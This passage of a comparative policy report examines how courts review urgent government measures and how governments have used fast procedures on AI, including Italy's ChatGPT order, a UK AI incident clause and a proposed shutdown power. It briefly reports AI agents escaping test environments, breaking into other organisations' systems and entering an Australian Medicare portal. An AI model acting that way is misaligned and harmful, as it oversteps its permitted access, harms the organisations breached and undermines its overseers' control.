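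Italy's leading recent ruling, the Corte costituzionale's *Sentenza 146/2024* (2024), concerned a decree-law of 10 May 2023 that, from 1 June, removed opera-house directors who were already 70, whatever their contracts said. Fabrizzi (2024), in *Una sentenza necessaria per stabilire un punto di non ritorno*, points out that the rule affected one man, Stéphane Lissner, who ran the San Carlo theatre in Naples.

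The constitution gives the government wide discretion to decide what is urgent, so the Court intervenes only if the lack of urgency is evident. One sign of this is a rule unrelated to the rest of the decree. The decree's preamble mentioned making public pension bodies and opera foundations more efficient, and its other chapters extended legal deadlines and dealt with social solidarity. None of this explained why a director had to leave within about three weeks. The judges found no explanation in the parliamentary debates either, and the state's lawyers could not give a convincing one when asked about the date at the hearing.

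The Court is concerned about unrelated rules because the short deadline for converting a decree leaves Parliament no time for a serious debate on a text that covers many subjects. A government could then use decree-laws in place of ordinary bills to get a guaranteed deadline. A decree may still cover several subjects, since a complicated emergency may need action in several fields, but its rules must share a purpose. The Court also pointed out that the constitution lets Parliament set up a shortened procedure for urgent bills, which could reduce the need for decree-laws.

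Parliament had converted the decree into law by the time of the ruling, but this did not cure the defect. In converting a decree, Parliament makes a political judgement about whether it wants the rule, while the Court decides whether the government was entitled to use a decree at all. The Court first took this position in 1995. Before then it had treated conversion as a cure, which made the urgency requirement almost impossible to enforce, because a decree-law lasts only 60 days and a case takes far longer.

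Even so, the Court has rarely used the power. According to *L'attuazione del PNRR tra prassi e giurisprudenza costituzionale* (Acierno, 2025), the Court struck down decree-law provisions for an evident lack of urgency in 2007 and 2008, and then not again for 16 years. It has more often struck down unrelated provisions that Parliament added during conversion. One explanation is that most cases reach the Court through ordinary judges, who may hesitate to refer a question that seems political. Judges can more easily compare the subject matter of two texts than decide how urgent a problem was.

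The opera case was also unusually easy. Fabrizzi thought the outcome was almost certain from the start, and the Court did not need to consider the complaint that the rule singled out one person. The ruling states a general principle firmly, but a government that hides a non-urgent rule among related ones may still get it through.

The timing of a decree can also cast doubt on its urgency. Santorelli (2026), in *La «doppia deliberazione» dei decreti-legge in Consiglio dei ministri*, counted 62 decree-laws since 1982 that the cabinet had approved more than once before they took effect. In 2025 it approved two decrees twice each, one 28 days apart and the other 18. The delays may come from disagreements within the governing coalition, but a government that can spend four weeks settling a text could have spent some of that time consulting people outside it. Santorelli wants the Court to take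 such gaps into account.

Finding someone who can bring a case is also hard. In December 2025, the Court ruled a challenge to that year's entire decree-law on security inadmissible, according to Corte costituzionale's *Decisioni dicembre 2025* (2025). The challengers argued that the decree lacked urgency, but they brought the case as a dispute between branches of the state rather than over someone's rights.

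### Spain: extraordinary and urgent need

Spain's Constitutional Court checks whether the government clearly explained the extraordinary and urgent need behind a decree-law, and whether the measures have a real connection with that need. The judges look for the explanation in the decree's preamble, the parliamentary debate and the official file. They leave the political choice to the government, and for many years they accepted its reasons.

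The Court first struck down a decree-law for lack of urgency in judgment 68/2007. The decree, from May 2002, had cut unemployment protection and made dismissals cheaper. The government had justified it in general terms, citing a changing economy and the need to act without delay. The judges found these reasons so abstract that they could have supported almost any reform at almost any time. The lower house had confirmed the decree, but as in Italy, its vote did not settle whether the government was entitled to use a decree-law.

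This test encourages a government to write better reasons, which helps the public only if the reasons are true. A drafter who knows the case law can cite a few figures and connect each measure to them. But opponents can check specific reasons more easily, as with the monthly counts of drone sightings in the United States.

### United Kingdom: the content of an Act

British judges will not set aside an Act on the ground that Parliament passed it too quickly. The Bill of Rights of 1689 bars courts from questioning proceedings in Parliament, and in *Pickin v British Railways Board* (1974) the House of Lords, then the highest court, refused to hear a claim that Parliament had been misled into passing an Act. But courts can quash regulations made by ministers, such as those that allowed the scooter trials, if they went beyond their powers.

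The Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014 shows how far judges could go when they reviewed the content of a law passed quickly. In April 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that required phone and internet companies to keep records of who contacted whom. The British government waited three months, then introduced a bill on 14 July to continue the practice. It became law on 17 July. Two members of Parliament, David Davis and Tom Watson, challenged the Act.

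The High Court ruled for the challengers exactly one year after the bill became law. It held that the main section broke EU law because it did not limit officials' access to the records to cases of serious crime, or require a court or independent body to approve access first. The judges said it was not for them to tell Parliament how long to spend on a bill, but remarked that laws made in haste are more likely to contain mistakes. They delayed the effect of their ruling until the end of March 2016 to allow proper scrutiny, which gave Parliament more time to fix the Act than it had taken to pass it.

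The High Court could set the section aside because EU law then took priority over British Acts. Since Brexit, that route has largely closed. Judges can still declare an Act incompatible with human rights, but the Act stays in force until Parliament changes it. Courts therefore have less power over a fast-track British Act than over an Italian or Spanish decree-law, so the time Parliament spends on it matters more.

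### Canada: the conditions in an emergency law

Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988 is a standing power, and judges can review whether the government met the conditions Parliament set for using it. The government first used the Act on 14 February 2022, against protests over Covid-19 rules. Hundreds of vehicles had occupied central Ottawa since late January, and other protesters had blocked border crossings. The government banned some public gatherings and told banks to freeze the accounts of people involved. It ended the emergency after nine days.

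To declare this kind of emergency, the government needs reasonable grounds to believe that there is a serious threat to national security and that neither the provinces nor any other Canadian law can deal with the situation. In January 2024 the Federal Court ruled that the government had not met these conditions, and the Federal Court of Appeal agreed in January 2026. In its summary of the ruling, *2026 FCA 6* (2026), the appeal court noted that Parliament had defined the terms narrowly to avoid the abuses of the previous law, the War Measures Act.

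Some of the facts supported using emergency powers, and others did not. According to the Federal Court of Appeal's *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026), about 500 trucks and other vehicles were still in central Ottawa when the government invoked the powers, and the city's police chief had warned that there might be no policing solution. In Alberta, police arrested 11 people and seized 14 firearms that day, but they made the arrests without the emergency powers. Police had also cleared the Ambassador Bridge, the country's busiest border crossing, the day before, after a court granted an ordinary injunction.

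The judges also found two breaches of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The ban on gatherings criminalized people who protested peacefully, and banks had to report customers' property to the authorities without a warrant. The appeal court accepted that the government had an important aim in cutting off money but found the scheme improvised and confused.

*Not Such an Emergency* (Administrative Law Matters, 2026) notes that courts in common-law countries have usually deferred to governments that declare an emergency. The Canadian government asked for the same deference because its decision came from the top of the executive. Mondaq's *Freedom Convoy Federal Court of Appeal Upholds Finding of No Emergency* explains that the court refused because the cabinet may choose whether to use the Emergencies Act only once the conditions for using it exist. Those conditions are a matter of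 law.

The government replied that the courts were judging with "20/20 hindsight", according to The Canadian Press' *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). This is a fair worry, since ministers had to decide while trucks were still arriving. Paul Rouleau, the judge who led a public inquiry, also concluded reluctantly in 2023 that the government had met the Act's threshold. But the courts asked what the government had reasonable grounds to believe at the time. They also objected to its reading of the Act, and that objection did not depend on how events turned out.

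The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the government's appeal, according to its docket, *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026). The last written arguments are due in May 2027, more than five years after the nine-day emergency.

### Do judges punish false urgency?

The table gives the time from each measure to the ruling named, and the judges' ground for that ruling. It uses the first ruling for Canada and the Supreme Court's ruling for the SEC.

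| Measure | Time to ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology** | | |
| US survey of crypto miners, 2024 | Four weeks | Temporary order, because the emergency was doubtful |
| US drone registration, 2015 | 17 months | Struck down for hobbyists: the FAA lacked the power |
| Indian banking circular, 2018 | 23 months | Struck down: disproportionate |
| South Korean guidance to banks, 2017 | Almost four years | Court declined to review it |
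| Italian freeze on hire-car licences, 2018 | Five and a half years | Struck down: disproportionate, among other grounds |
| **Other subjects** | | |
| US penalties for truck engines, 2012 | Four and a half months | Struck down: no good cause |
| British data retention Act, 2014 | One year | Main section unlawful under EU law |
| Italian rule on opera directors, 2023 | 14 months | Struck down: no evident urgency |
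| Canadian emergency measures, 2022 | 23 months | Unlawful: conditions not met and rights infringed |
| SEC trading suspensions, 1973 | Four and a half years | Unlawful: no power to repeat the orders |
| Spanish unemployment decree-law, 2002 | Five years | Struck down: no urgent need |

Judges stopped four of the technology measures, but only the survey of miners was stopped for false urgency, by a provisional order in Texas. The other three failed because the government lacked the power or had gone too far. This fits the hypothesis that urgency measures fail more often for lack of authority or proportionality than for false urgency. The measures on other subjects cannot test it, because the report includes several of them as leading cases on urgency.

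The same pattern appears in a less selective source, a list by the Servizio Studi del Senato e della Camera of the state laws that the Italian Constitutional Court struck down in one quarter of 2024. Six of the provisions struck down came from decree-laws, but the Court struck down only one of the six, the rule on opera directors, for lack of urgency. In another case, about payments by suppliers of medical devices, the region of Campania had also argued that there was no urgent need, but the Court rejected that argument and struck down the provision for other reasons.

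American courts have shown a similar preference in cases decided quickly. In January 2022, on the same day it allowed the vaccination rule for health workers, the Supreme Court suspended a temporary emergency rule requiring vaccination or testing at large companies. The majority held that the workplace safety agency probably had no power to impose such a broad public health measure, though it did not deny that Covid-19 was dangerous.

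Judges have good reasons to decide cases on legal power or proportionality rather than urgency. They can interpret a statute themselves, while urgency depends on predictions that ministers and officials are usually better placed to make. A ruling on power or proportionality also settles more, because the government cannot fix the rule just by taking comments.

But the count partly reflects what the law let judges decide. Neither the Indian central bank's powers nor the Korean guidance depended on proof of an emergency, so false urgency was not a separate legal ground for challenging them. The judges in the drone case did not rule on whether the emergency was real. Of the five technology cases, only the Texas case produced a ruling on that question, and the government lost. The government also lost on it in the appeals court's ruling on captioned phones, another technology case. Governments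 have seldom lost over false urgency, but that record does not show that judges will accept a weak claim of urgency when they have to rule on it.

### Measures that end before a ruling

A ruling that takes a year or more comes too late for many urgency measures. A European data protection order lasts at most three months, and Bird sued over Beverly Hills' six-month scooter ban more than three months after it began. In the table, only the order on the mining survey and the ruling on truck engines came within six months.

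Once a measure has expired, a court may decide there is nothing left to rule on. The US Supreme Court made an exception in *Sloan* because the SEC could issue another order, and each would end before any court could review it. Spain's Constitutional Court ruled on the 2002 decree-law although parliament had replaced it with an ordinary law that December. Canada's courts ruled long after the emergency had ended. Such rulings cannot give people back the time they lost, but they clarify the limits for future governments and can help people claim compensation.

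An end date can also help a government avoid a final defeat in court, because the law may expire and a new one replace it before the case ends. The British government appealed against the ruling on the 2014 Act, and the Court of Appeal sent questions to the EU's Court of Justice. On 21 December 2016, ten days before the Act was due to expire, the Court of Justice ruled that EU law did not allow general retention of everyone's records. The Court of Appeal gave its final ruling against the expired Act in January 2018, after Parliament had passed a new law on the same subject.

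The main remedy for this problem is interim relief, a court order that suspends a measure, or protects one person from it, until the court decides the case. An American judge normally asks whether the challenger is likely to win, whether waiting would cause harm that money cannot repair, how that harm compares with the harm the order would cause the other side, and what the public interest requires. Courts elsewhere ask similar questions.

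An interim order can decide the whole dispute, as one did in the case over the survey of crypto miners. In Naples, a judge provisionally returned Lissner to his post while the constitutional question was still open. In India, no court suspended the banking circular, and the exchanges had lost most of their business by the time the Supreme Court ruled.

Interim relief carries risks too, because the judge must decide quickly, often from written evidence that the other side has had little time to answer. If the measure would have prevented deaths, suspending it for a few months could do more harm than leaving a bad rule in force. A judge can reduce this risk by protecting only the challenger, or by suspending only the part of the measure that does irreversible damage. In India, for example, a court could have let exchanges keep their existing accounts but left the ban on new accounts in place.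 Customers could then have withdrawn their money, and the central bank could still have kept the trade from growing until the judges ruled.

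## How have governments used fast procedures on AI?

Governments have used several of these shortcuts on artificial intelligence since 2023. Italy's data protection authority stopped ChatGPT with a provisional order. The United States issued an interim final rule on AI chips and dropped it four months later. British ministers added powers over AI companies to a cyber security bill that was near the end of its passage. The European Commission has a standing power. American security officials have reportedly asked two companies to stop some of their research without using any legal procedure to make the request.

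### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, four months after the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the company to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, effective immediately. Ten days earlier, a software fault had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details.

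The Garante also had objections unrelated to the leak. OpenAI had not told people that it was using their data, and the authority saw no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train the chatbot. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people. OpenAI's terms excluded children under 13, but the company did not check users' ages.

The Garante's president signed the order alone, without hearing from OpenAI first, under an internal rule for cases that cannot wait for a board meeting. Such an order lapses unless the board ratifies it at its next meeting, much as an Italian decree-law lapses without a vote in parliament. The three-month limit on urgent orders under European data protection law did not apply, because OpenAI had no base in the EU at the time and so the Garante had no duty to consult its counterparts in other countries.

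The order therefore had no end date. OpenAI could have challenged it in an Italian court, but it blocked Italian users and negotiated instead. On 11 April the Garante set its conditions, most of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data, and let people object to that use and have false information corrected or deleted. It could no longer rely on its contract with users as the legal basis for training. It also had to start asking users their age immediately and introduce a system to verify their ages by the end of September.

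ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. By then, OpenAI had given people throughout Europe a way to object to the use of their data for training, so an order that applied only in Italy also affected users in other countries.

The full investigation took much longer. In December 2024 the Garante announced a fine of €15 million and told OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and challenged it in court. The company had made the main changes before anyone ruled on whether it had broken the law.

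This kind of order works best on a company that wants to stay in the country. In January 2025 the Garante asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what data its chatbot collected. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante immediately issued a similar order, but it had less leverage.

### Britain's late clause on AI incidents

British ministers used a different shortcut in October 2026 when they added a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill instead of fast-tracking a bill or making emergency regulations. The bill had already passed through the Commons at an ordinary pace. It updates the UK's only cross-sector cyber security rules, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). It covers essential services such as health, energy and drinking water, as well as data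 centres.

During the summer it was unclear how far the bill covered AI. Two peers, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones, proposed adding AI products and services to the digital services that the bill regulates. According to their note in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), they wanted to find out whether the bill's wording already included chatbots and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

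A new prime minister had taken office in July and appointed a minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, who attends cabinet. On 12 October, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that agents might behave unexpectedly or go beyond their instructions, and that the government could not rely only on AI companies to assess such risks. He was considering how to strengthen the bill, and the options included identifying and reporting near misses and investigating AI incidents properly so that others could learn from them. He promised to consider proposals with members of both Houses, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out.

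The government tabled its clause a week later, on 19 October. Its stated aim was to understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation (detailed regulations made by ministers) and consultation with industry would follow.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that ministers would have broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require developers to test their own models. They could impose sanctions on a company that refused. Smith, who is critical of the clause, thinks it would apply to developers through the bill's rules on critical suppliers, the firms that essential services depend on. If an energy company used an AI model, both the model and its developer could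 come under the bill. The same could happen if the energy company had built its own tool on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, even if the developer did not know the energy company existed.

#### One day of scrutiny

Smith objects mainly to the timing. The government tabled the clause for report stage, the last stage at which peers make substantial changes to a bill. She expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to scrutinise the clause in either House.

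The AI clause appeared seven days before the debate, half the usual gap before report stage on a long and complex bill. It also missed the detailed scrutiny of committee stage in both Houses. A clause added in the Lords must still go back to the Commons for a vote, but MPs debate Lords amendments briefly and without a committee stage.

The committees that usually warn Parliament about such powers had already finished examining the bill. The Constitution Committee's *3rd Report* (2026) came out on 1 July, and the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee's *7th Report* (2026) on 21 July, about three months before the clause existed. The Delegated Powers Committee checks how much law a bill lets ministers make alone, which is the main question about a clause that leaves its details to regulations.

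The government can fairly reply that nobody has to obey the clause until ministers have made those regulations, and that they will consult industry first. This makes the British case milder than Singapore's footpath ban or India's banking circular, both of which took effect within a day of being announced. But the consultation comes after Parliament has granted the power, so it is too late for companies to argue that ministers should not be able to order inspections, though they can still suggest how inspections should work.

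One subsection of the bill also let ministers change, by regulation, the consultation and parliamentary scrutiny required for its codes of practice, so they could later weaken some consultation duties. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) includes an amendment that Lord Clement-Jones tabled to delete this power, in response to a recommendation by the Delegated Powers Committee.

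#### What a longer debate could have covered

The amendments peers had tabled by late August show that some of the questions behind the clause were already in dispute. Narayan wanted to learn from near misses. Baroness Neville-Jones wanted to narrow the bill's definition of an incident from an event "capable of having" a harmful effect to one "likely to have" it, which would exclude many near misses. If an agent broke into a hospital's network and did no damage, that might count as an incident under the bill's wording but not under hers. Baroness Harding wanted more reporting, including a final report on the cause of an incident within a month of the full notification.

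Lord Ravensdale's amendment would have barred regulators from designating a company as a critical supplier solely because it supplied one essential service. They would have had to consider how many services depended on the supplier and whether others could replace it. An AI developer would not have come under the bill just because one energy company used its model. The amendment would also have required official guidance, after consultation with the industry, to keep the bill's 12 sectoral regulators consistent. It may not have been the right limit, but peers proposed it before they knew that the government would use the bill to regulate AI developers.

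Smith also worries that more regulation will delay British access to the best models, nearly all of which come from the US and China. She cites Centre for the Governance of AI research finding that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11 per cent in the EU. These delays happened under existing law, so we can't tell from them what the new clause would add. The higher EU figure does suggest that stricter rules may reduce access somewhat, which matters because British firms partly rely on foreign models to defend themselves. The week the government tabled the clause, researchers using OpenAI's tools found a flaw in PHP, a programming language that by one estimate runs on 70 per cent of websites.

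Parliament already had a slower proposal on AI in front of it. On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator, because many regulators each deal with some harms from AI and nobody co-ordinates them. It also called for a ban on the most dangerous uses, strong sanctions and more responsibility for AI developers. The committee of MPs and peers had spent more than a year on its inquiry, held ten sessions with witnesses and received over 70 written submissions.

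The government had two months to reply to the committee but tabled its own clause after five weeks. The committee's proposal mostly dealt with discrimination, privacy and redress, while the government's clause mostly dealt with cyber security. A separate AI bill would probably have taken at least another year, whereas the cyber bill was available in October 2026. If ministers had missed it, they would have had to wait for another suitable bill.

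### Proposals for a power to shut AI down

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, drafted a new clause for the bill's report stage in the Commons to let ministers switch off a dangerous AI system. Its 11 other sponsors were seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one Plaid Cymru MP and an independent.

Under Sobel (2026), in *Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, regulations could let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or of AI systems running in it. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

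1. Someone or something has compromised a network or information system that the bill protects.
2. An AI system caused or contributed to this, whether or not a person was directing it.
3. The result poses a catastrophic risk, defined as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life.

The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. Data centres would have to prepare by installing the equipment needed to obey an order, setting up secure communications with the government and holding regular exercises. Before reopening, an operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to stop it happening again. The clause set no maximum length for a shutdown.

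Sobel's clause let companies appeal to the High Court, which could confirm, change or cancel the requirements and order compensation. However, this right applied only to the minister's enforcement powers, which cover operators that are breaking the regulations or may be about to. A data centre that obeyed the first order would have had no special right of appeal, although it could still have sought ordinary judicial review.

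The definition of an emergency also has a gap. It covers only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services, so a model that escaped from a company's own tests before release might not qualify, however much damage it was doing.

The Commons held its remaining debates on the bill on 16 June 2026. The clause on emergency powers apparently did not get into the bill, since Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported that peers were asking for similar powers by September. The other half of the problem is that British firms depend on foreign technology. A minister can close data centres only in Britain, and cutting off a foreign model would also cut off the British services that use it. In June, MPs had rejected, by 255 votes to 77, a proposal to make the government publish a strategy for reducing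 the risks of relying on foreign technology.

The government's October clause covers inspecting and testing AI and learning from incidents. Narayan announced separate work, then at an early stage, on how the government should respond when agents cause serious harm. It involves the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. The bill also lets ministers give directions when national security is at risk. This might cover some of the situations Sobel had in mind, though without his seven-day report on each shutdown.

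Sobel's proposal would have taken longer to adopt, because Parliament would have settled the trigger, the report and some of the remedies in advance. A minister could then have acted faster, within hours.

### The American rule on AI chips

The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Officials worried that Chinese companies were getting the chips through other countries, or renting them in foreign data centres. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department released its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an interim final rule that extended the controls to most of the world.

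The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips with few restrictions. China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained almost entirely unable to buy them. Everyone else faced limits on how much computing power they could buy, unless a company met strict security conditions. The rule also controlled exports of unpublished model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for the most powerful models.

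An agency usually needs good cause to skip notice and comment, but a 2018 Act exempts export controls from the ordinary rule-making procedure and from the usual form of judicial review. The department therefore did not need to prove an emergency. A company that challenged the rule had little chance in court unless it could argue that the department had broken the Act or the constitution.

The rule took effect at once, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May, which was also the deadline for comments. The department could therefore have published a proposal in January, taken comments for the same four months, and still had a rule in place soon afterwards. But a proposal would have left the decision to the next administration, whereas under an interim final rule the controls would start in May unless the new officials stopped them.

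On 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. It argued that the rule would have burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Companies that had spent four months preparing had no say in the rule's introduction or its withdrawal, because the department did not consult anyone on either.

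### The European Commission's standing powers

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission standing powers over general-purpose AI models. Developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

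The European Commission's powers under the EU's AI Act come with steps that take time. The Commission first asks for documents. It can then evaluate the model if the documents are not enough or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, meaning one that could affect the whole European market. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by sending the Commission an alert. If the evaluation raises serious and well-founded concerns, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and the Act sets no time limit on a restriction. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

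The EU's AI Act went through the ordinary legislative procedure, which took more than three years. Neither the Commission's April 2021 proposal nor the accompanying impact assessment had a chapter on general-purpose models. Governments and members of the European Parliament worked out that chapter during the negotiations, mostly after the release of ChatGPT. Like the UK, the EU added its rules for these models to a law designed for something else while it was still being negotiated, but it spent about a year negotiating them.

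An early test of the European Commission's existing powers over AI came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had broken out of test environments and got into other organisations' systems. By mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month. The Commission didn't need to pass a new law, but it still took months to move from the incidents towards a formal case.

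The companies may also have a defence. The Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the incidents. If they are right, the Commission's powers would have the same gap as Sobel's clause, at the stage when even a new model's developer knows least about it.

### Requests with no legal procedure

In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) adds that the agency wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate with it. The companies had used AI to find weaknesses in encryption methods and had told the government about them. They said the weaknesses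 posed no immediate threat to the public.

On 5 December, the companies said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against the use of their models to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

A private request has one advantage here, because a published rule on which research must stop would tell attackers where to look. The FAA faced the same problem with bombs hidden in drones. But no statute set the conditions for the private request, and the agency has published no reasons or end date. An American court would probably find nothing to review, because the agency did not order anyone to do anything.

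South Korea's Constitutional Court dismissed the complaint about crypto guidance for much the same reason. Like the Korean banks, the companies have reasons to stay on good terms with the government, so it is hard to judge how free either group was to refuse. Outsiders who rely on the same encryption have even less chance to object, because they learned of the request only from a newspaper.

The UK relies on informal arrangements for an important part of its AI policy. In an October statement, Narayan described weeks of talks with AI companies and the US government to keep the AI Security Institute's pre-release access to the most powerful models. The institute was then testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon and other models. Narayan mentioned no law requiring the companies to give this access. If Smith is right about the new clause, it would let ministers require some of the testing that they now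 have to negotiate.

### Australia after the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal that holds data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister thought the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". In November the government was still planning its response, so companies had no new rule to obey or challenge.

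The three months of silence hindered Australia's government more than the speed of its law-making did. No urgency procedure could have helped during that time, because the government did not know that anything had happened. A duty to report such incidents within days would have helped more, but it has to be in place before a breach occurs. The British clause, which aims to improve understanding of how incidents happen, is partly an attempt to create such a duty.

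### The AI measures compared

The measures differ most in how easily a company can challenge them. Italy's order was the fastest, and OpenAI had a clear right to challenge it in court. The American chip rule bound far more companies, which had much weaker grounds to sue. The security agency's request left companies with nothing to sue over.

| Measure | Trigger | Procedure | Term | Right of challenge |
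|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's order against ChatGPT, 2023 | A data leak and doubts about the legal basis for training | Provisional order signed by the authority's president | No end date; lasted four weeks | Appeal to an Italian court |
| US rule on AI chips and models, 2025 | Chips reaching China through other countries | Interim final rule, exempt from notice and comment | No end date; dropped after four months, before most duties began | Very limited |
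| UK clause on AI incidents, 2026 | Growing risk from AI agents | Government amendment at the Lords' report stage | Part of a permanent Act, with regulations to follow | Courts can review the regulations but not Parliament's haste |
| Sobel's shutdown clause, 2026 (proposed) | Catastrophic risk from an AI system | Standing power, with a report to Parliament in seven days | No limit on a shutdown | High Court, at least against enforcement |
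| European Commission's powers, from August 2026 | Breach of the AI Act or a systemic risk | Standing power with documents, evaluation and a hearing before any fine | No limit on a restriction | The EU's courts |
| US request on cryptography, 2026 | Weaknesses that the companies found and reported | None | None reported | Probably none |
| Australia's plans, 2026 | An agent's entry into a Medicare portal | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | Nothing yet to challenge |

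## What safeguards would make a rapid AI intervention legitimate?

Italy's four-week order against ChatGPT would probably have ended before a court could rule on it, so safeguards on a fast measure need to work while it is in force. The earlier cases suggest eight: published reasons and evidence, a narrow target, a quick hearing for those affected, a fixed end date, a fuller procedure for renewal, independent review within days, answers to comments, and compensation or correction if the measure proves wrong.

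Since 2009, Britain's House of Lords has tried to get ministers to justify hurried bills, and the 2025 rescue of the Scunthorpe steelworks tested how well that works.

### The Lords committee's eight questions

In its 2009 report, the House of Lords Constitution Committee recommended that a minister who wants to fast-track a bill should make a statement to the Lords when the bill arrives, and put the same details in the explanatory notes. The minister would have to answer eight questions:

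1. Why is fast-tracking necessary?
2. What justifies it for each part of the bill?
3. What has the government done to give Parliament as much time as possible?
4. How far have interested parties and outside groups been able to influence the policy?
5. Does the bill have a sunset clause and a renewal procedure? If not, why not?
6. Does it provide for effective review after it becomes law? If not, why not?
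7. Has anyone assessed whether existing law would be enough?
8. Have the relevant parliamentary committees had a chance to examine it?

The committee asked ministers to give reasons because several witnesses distrusted a certificate without them. Ministers already certify that their bills respect human rights. Brice Dickson, a human rights lawyer, thought those statements had achieved little, mainly because ministers don't have to explain them in detail. The Law Society wanted the Speakers of both Houses to check the minister's case. Anthony Bradley objected that a Speaker would come under heavy pressure to agree and would then take the blame. The committee rejected the idea.

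That left peers to judge the answers. If the committee found them inadequate, it would advise the House not to suspend the rule against taking two stages of a bill on one day. But Baroness Royall, the government's leader in the Lords, told the committee that the motion to suspend the rule "usually just goes through".

### How the questions worked in 2025

According to the Conservative MP Alex Burghart, the steel bill was not ready until 9.30 on the morning of the debate. MPs reached the committee stage after 2 p.m., and the timetable left no time to debate any amendment (record republished by Parallel Parliament, 2025).

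The government answered the committee's questions in the bill's explanatory notes, but gave no reasons for omitting a sunset clause or for seeing no need for a review. Baroness Laing, a member of the committee, complained about this in the Lords.

Baroness Jones, the minister, argued against a fixed end date when peers pressed her. She said that the situation was unpredictable and that with a fixed date ministers might have to "come back to Parliament and do it all again" (Parallel Parliament, *All 5 contributions to the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2024-26*, 2025). When Lord Hunt, a Conservative peer, asked her to expand, she replied that steel was a volatile sector and that ministers might need the powers at other times. The Business Secretary had told MPs the same day that he did not want the powers "a minute longer than is necessary".

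Lord Hunt proposed that the main power in the steel bill should end after a year, but withdrew the amendment after the minister promised a Lords debate within six months and updates every four sitting weeks (Parallel Parliament, *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Bill Debate*, 2025). Less than four weeks after the Act passed, the House of Lords Constitution Committee published *Fast-track legislation and the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* (2025). According to Ghazi, the committee could not see why the government had left its plans for reporting to Parliament out of the bill. The government replied two months later in *Letter from Baroness Jones to Lord Strathclyde, Chair of the Constitution Committee* (Jones, 2025).

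The Lords held their debate on 23 October, eleven days late, and the Commons held none. By then the government had made about £270 million available to keep British Steel running. According to Westminster Brief's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* (2025), a new minister promised a statement on whether to keep or repeal the Act once the government had agreed a solution with the owner. The government repeated that promise in early 2026, in a written answer published by UK Parliament, when the cost had reached about £370 million. In June 2026, MPs considered a clause to repeal the Act, part of a wider bill to let ministers nationalise steel firms (Valerie Vaz MP's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill*).

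The questions helped somewhat, because they let Baroness Laing point to exactly what was missing on the day, and peers won a debate and regular updates. But the government faced no consequence for leaving two of the questions without a proper answer. A stronger rule would set a default for such cases. For example, if the notes gave no reason for leaving out a sunset clause, the Act would expire after a year.

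### Reasons, a narrow target and a quick hearing

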